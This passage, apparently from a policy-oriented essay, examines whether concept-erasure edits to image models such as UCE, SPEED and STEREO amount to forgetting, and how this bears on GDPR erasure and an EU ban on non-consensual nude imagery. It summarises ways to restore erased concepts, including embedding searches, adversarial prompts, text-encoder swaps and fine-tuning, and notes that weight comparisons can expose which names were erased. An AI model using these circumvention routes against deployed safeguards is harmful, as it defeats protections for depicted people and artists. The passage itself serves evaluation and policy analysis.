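The harm from weakening the network is well documented for gradient ascent, large task vectors and STEREO. George and colleagues cite an analysis that helps explain this harm by showing that the material to forget and the material to keep are statistically related, so raising the loss on the material to forget can push the model away from what retraining would have produced. The entanglement limit suggests a similar problem for edits that act smoothly on a layer's activations. Meta-unlearning avoids part of the problem by making relearning harder, though it isn't claimed to remove the original knowledge.

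It is plausible, but not established, that removing a concept must damage the model's other abilities. A model trained only on the digits 1 to 9 never learns to draw a zero, and this needn't make it worse at drawing the other nine. So weights can exist that lack one concept and keep the rest, at least when the concept isn't just a combination of things the model must know anyway. The difficulty is reaching such weights from a model that has already learned the concept, and low scores on a set of probes can't confirm that an edit has done so.

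## By which standard does an edit count as forgetting?

No set of probes can confirm that a concept is gone, so whether an edit counts as forgetting depends on how strict a standard is used. The table lists four possible standards, from least to most demanding, and shows how UCE's edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 compare with each.

| Standard | What it requires | Does a UCE edit meet it? |
|---|---|---|
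| Name standard | No picture of the concept when the prompt names it | Mostly for single objects, much less for nudity |
| Input standard | No picture of the concept from any input | No, a search finds inputs that restore it |
| Knowledge standard | Nothing in the weights that helps the model produce it | No, the layers that draw it stay as they were |
| Retraining standard | The behaviour of a model trained without the concept | Almost certainly not, though nobody has trained such a model to compare |

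Most published scores use the name standard. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) recommends that evaluations of diffusion models check more than whether the concept has disappeared from a few samples. It points to UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that scores the removal of objects and styles on seven automated measures.

Taken literally, the input standard is impossible to meet, because random noise can produce almost any picture and an uploaded photograph can supply most of one. A usable version has to specify a set of inputs $Y$ and a tolerance $\delta$, and then require

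$$\max_{y\in Y}\;P(\text{the picture shows the concept}\mid y)\;\le\;\delta .$$

The choice of $Y$ matters a lot. Lu and colleagues restored the objects UCE had removed far more often by searching over embeddings than over ordinary text.

The knowledge standard is harder to define, because the ability to draw stone walls, roofs and pointed windows also helps a model draw a church. If that ability counts as residual knowledge, removing churches means removing much of architecture. The standard could instead count only what the model learned from images of churches. The obvious way to measure that is to compare the edited model with one trained without those images, so the knowledge standard would then depend on the retraining standard for its meaning.

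A model can meet the retraining standard and still fail the others. CommonCanvas still learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's snapshots. Even if every picture of a concept is removed from the training data, a model may be able to assemble the concept from parts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a retrained model could still produce from what it has learned about other phone numbers. So although the retraining standard is the strictest about a model's weights, it guarantees little about the model's outputs.

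### Why an edit might be enough

Suppose a painter asks a company that hosts an image model to stop the model from imitating her work. The company's users can type prompts and receive pictures, but they can't insert an embedding, swap the text encoder or fine-tune the weights. Anything the model still contains about her after an edit therefore affects their pictures only if a prompt brings it out.

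With a closed-form edit, the company can act on her request the same day. If the request came from an impostor, or if the edit spoils images from harmless prompts, the company can take her name off the list and recompute the matrices from the original weights in seconds. Retraining would take far longer, both to remove the concept and to restore it. The edit can also be fairly precise if the company chooses the method and the preserved concepts well. After SPEED removed 100 celebrities, a detector recognised the other celebrities almost as often as before.

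Bogen and colleagues criticize unlearning, but they lend this argument some support. They write that people who ask for unlearning often seem to care mainly about suppressing outputs, and that research meant to influence policy should perhaps focus on that. They also describe a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain results about a person out of its search pages in the relevant countries, but did not necessarily require it to delete the information from its underlying storage. The court accepted measures that at least "seriously discourage" searchers in the Union from reaching the links. If the law can treat a person as forgotten when a search for her name no longer leads to a page that still exists, one might say that a model has forgotten her when its users can no longer reach what it learned about her.

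This case is weakest in assuming that prompts don't bring the concept back. Gong and colleagues found that prompts written without access to the edited model still defeated UCE's nudity edit 33% of the time. A company can add filters for prompts and pictures and close the accounts of users who keep trying, but then the edit is only one of several safeguards. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter against Spiderman needs information about Spiderman to recognise him, probably from training on pictures of him. The service as a whole would then retain the concept even if the image model had lost it completely.

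### Why suppression isn't removal

Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs can't replace removing information. Information that remains in the weights may resurface when someone uses the model in an unusual way, and it may also influence pictures that don't show the concept. For example, after an edit redirects a painter's name to "art", her paintings may still affect how the model draws a wheat field when the prompt doesn't mention her.

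They also object to inferring what a model contains from its outputs. They add that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are more like alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers want.

Bogen and colleagues' last concern is that a judge or legislator may take "unlearning" to mean that a company can delete one thing from a model and leave everything else unchanged. They compare this belief to the hope for a computer that can do everything except infringe copyright. They advise researchers not to claim that unlearning alone makes a model comply with any policy one likes.

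The argument for hosted services shows only that suppression may be good enough for a particular purpose, so it leaves these objections unanswered. A company can truthfully say that its service no longer imitates the painter on request, and outsiders can test that claim, but a redirection edit doesn't justify saying that the model has forgotten her.

### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone who downloads an edited model can try to recover the unwanted concept by searching for embeddings, loading the original text encoder if the edit changed it, or fine-tuning the model on that concept. The $Y$ in the input standard then includes everything the software accepts. Residual knowledge also matters in practice, because further training can bring it out. A publisher can't rely on filters either. As Bogen and colleagues note, open weights can't implement system-level safeguards on their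 own, so each developer who builds on them has to add some.

An edit still has some use in a released model, because most people who download the model will probably use it unmodified. But the practical case for calling the edit forgetting depended on users having no other way to generate the concept, which is no longer true.

Comparing released weights with the original can also reveal what the editor removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in seconds, without generating any pictures. For UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its method identified the exact set of removed objects in every test, with sets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 objects, and didn't need the number of objects in advance. Across 16 combinations of an editing method and an image model, it recovered the exact set at least 98% of the time on average. The combinations included STEREO,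 whose edits resist attempts to restore the concept.

These results apply to edits that left the model working well, and the list of candidate words had to include the removed concepts. Success isn't surprising for UCE, at least, because its formula computes the weight change from the embedding of the unwanted name. An edit that hides a concept from users can leave a record of it in the weights.

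It hardly matters if the edited weights reveal that garbage trucks were erased. But Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that removes a few individuals for privacy reasons. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, and nothing in it shows which of them the provider chose to protect, but the edited weights could reveal their names.

Retraining would not necessarily keep the list secret either. Deng and colleagues also compared pictures from the original and edited models for 1,000 candidate names. This identified the removed concept in 92% of the models from which UCE had removed one, but only 37% of the removed concepts when UCE had removed five, even though the researchers supplied the correct number. A retrained model would presumably also draw a removed person differently than the original did, so the same comparison might expose that person. Comparing weights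 should be less informative, because retraining changes all of them.

### What would a model draw for a name it had never met?

The retraining standard also creates a problem for redirection that has little to do with residual knowledge. Let $c$ be the unwanted name and $c^*$ the safe target. Write $p_E(\cdot\mid c)$ for the distribution of pictures that the edited model makes for the name, and $p_R(\cdot\mid c)$ for the retrained model's. A perfect redirection gives $p_E(\cdot\mid c)=p_E(\cdot\mid c^*)$. Suppose also that the two models draw the safe target alike, so that $p_E(\cdot\mid c^*)=p_R(\cdot\mid c^*)$. Then for any measure of distance $d$,

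$$d\big(p_E(\cdot\mid c),\,p_R(\cdot\mid c)\big)=d\big(p_R(\cdot\mid c^*),\,p_R(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The edited model therefore matches the retrained one only if the retrained model would generate the same images for the concept's name as for the safe target.

A model retrained without the unwanted concept probably wouldn't draw the same pictures as an edited model. A model trained without pictures of Grumpy Cat might draw a cat that looks cross, because it has learned both words, while Kumari and colleagues' edit aims for an ordinary cat. The result for "Van Gogh painting" is harder to guess. If engineers retrained only the denoising network, the old text encoder might still place his name near the names of similar painters, and the network might draw something post-impressionist. If they retrained the encoder too, "Van" might lead to a vehicle or a Dutch landscape. There is no reason to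 expect exactly the pictures that the model makes for "painting".

The substitution is therefore evidence of the edit. Someone who finds that a famous name has no more effect than the word "art" can suspect that the model was edited, even without seeing the weights. An editor might get closer to the retraining standard by redirecting the name to an invented one, since the model's response to an unfamiliar name gives some idea of how a retrained model would respond to the original name. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning when they chose "I don't know" as the safe target for language models.

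This kind of failure seems much less serious than leaving the painter's style in the network. A suspiciously generic picture reveals that someone edited the model, but it doesn't help anyone imitate her. Both failures are departures from the retrained model, so an edit could fail the retraining standard for a reason that the person who requested the edit wouldn't care about.

Testing an edit against the standard would also take more than one retrained model. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data may give significantly different outputs for the same prompt. In a United States copyright case, a company accused of copying might retrain its model without an artist's work, show that the new model produces much the same picture, and argue that her work made no difference. They reject this argument because other copies of the work, or pictures derived from it, may remain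 in the training data. If the retrained model produces a different picture, the artist might argue that her work did make a difference, but they find this argument flawed too, because the change could be due to chance.

### A duty to erase personal data

Lawyers haven't settled whether Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation applies to trained models. If it does, it seems to call for the retraining standard, applied to one person's records, though Bogen and colleagues say its exceptions cover some uses in the public interest and some research. If the complaint is only that a company used someone's photographs without consent, suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy, as Bogen and colleagues explain. It may also not matter that the model can still infer things about that person from data the company was entitled to use.

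Suppose a company redirects a woman's name to "a woman", and no prompt produces her face any more. The company may not have met the duty, because her photographs still influence the weights. Retraining without them may well meet it, even if the new model occasionally draws someone who looks just like her.

Like a filter, redirection requires the company to keep a record of the name it is supposed to forget, at least until it has computed the edit, and for longer if it wants to be able to recompute it. The findings of Deng and colleagues suggest that outsiders might be able to recover the name if the company releases the edited weights.

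Even if Article 17 does apply to models, someone has to decide whether to remove only her portraits or also family photographs and street scenes with her in the background. The tools for finding these pictures in a very large collection also make mistakes. Regulators would have to decide how closely a method that uses less compute must approximate retraining. If full removal proved infeasible, they might accept suppression, as in the Google case. Bogen and colleagues expect that a regulator would then use the difficulty of extracting the suppressed information to judge whether the company had made a reasonable or proportionate effort.

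### A ban on what a system may generate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concerns outputs. It adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

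Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

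Companies that put a system on the market break the law if they intend it to produce such material. They also break the law if the system's design or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. Those who use a system break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

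None of this requires a model to forget anything. The regulation's introductory recitals state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability. Their examples of possible safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters, but not model editing. Safeguards are adequate if they keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

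The ban thus seems to require a limited form of the input standard, in which $Y$ contains whatever users can be expected to try without significant technical modification, and regulators or courts decide on $\delta$. Meeting the name standard wouldn't be enough, because people will probably rephrase a prompt when the obvious word fails. A UCE edit alone looks inadequate for a model that produces nudity easily, since it removed fewer than half of the nude images in Novello and Tonello's test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Meeting the retraining standard might not be enough either. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered explicit images out of its training data, still produced exposed body parts in Gandikota and colleagues' test.

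Removing "nudity" from a model also doesn't match what the law prohibits. The ban doesn't cover nude pictures that show no identifiable person or those made with the person's explicit consent. A picture doesn't show whether its subject consented, so an edit to the weights can't make that distinction. Redirecting all nudity would block lawful art along with unlawful images. The ban also covers manipulating existing pictures, so a company would have to test what its model does with an uploaded photograph, because editing the prompt's keys and values doesn't change how the model handles the photograph.

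The largest uncertainty concerns released weights. Article 5's new paragraphs don't define "significant technical modification". Replacing an edited text encoder with a public one takes no training, so a court might not consider it significant. Fine-tuning the model on pictures of the unwanted concept takes more work, but it can be done in minutes. The recitals say that corrective measures have to be reasonable given how a company distributes its system, and mention open-source releases as an example. This may excuse a publisher from fixing copies it can no longer reach, but it doesn't settle which safeguards the weights needed before release. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans, and The Brussels Times reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027.
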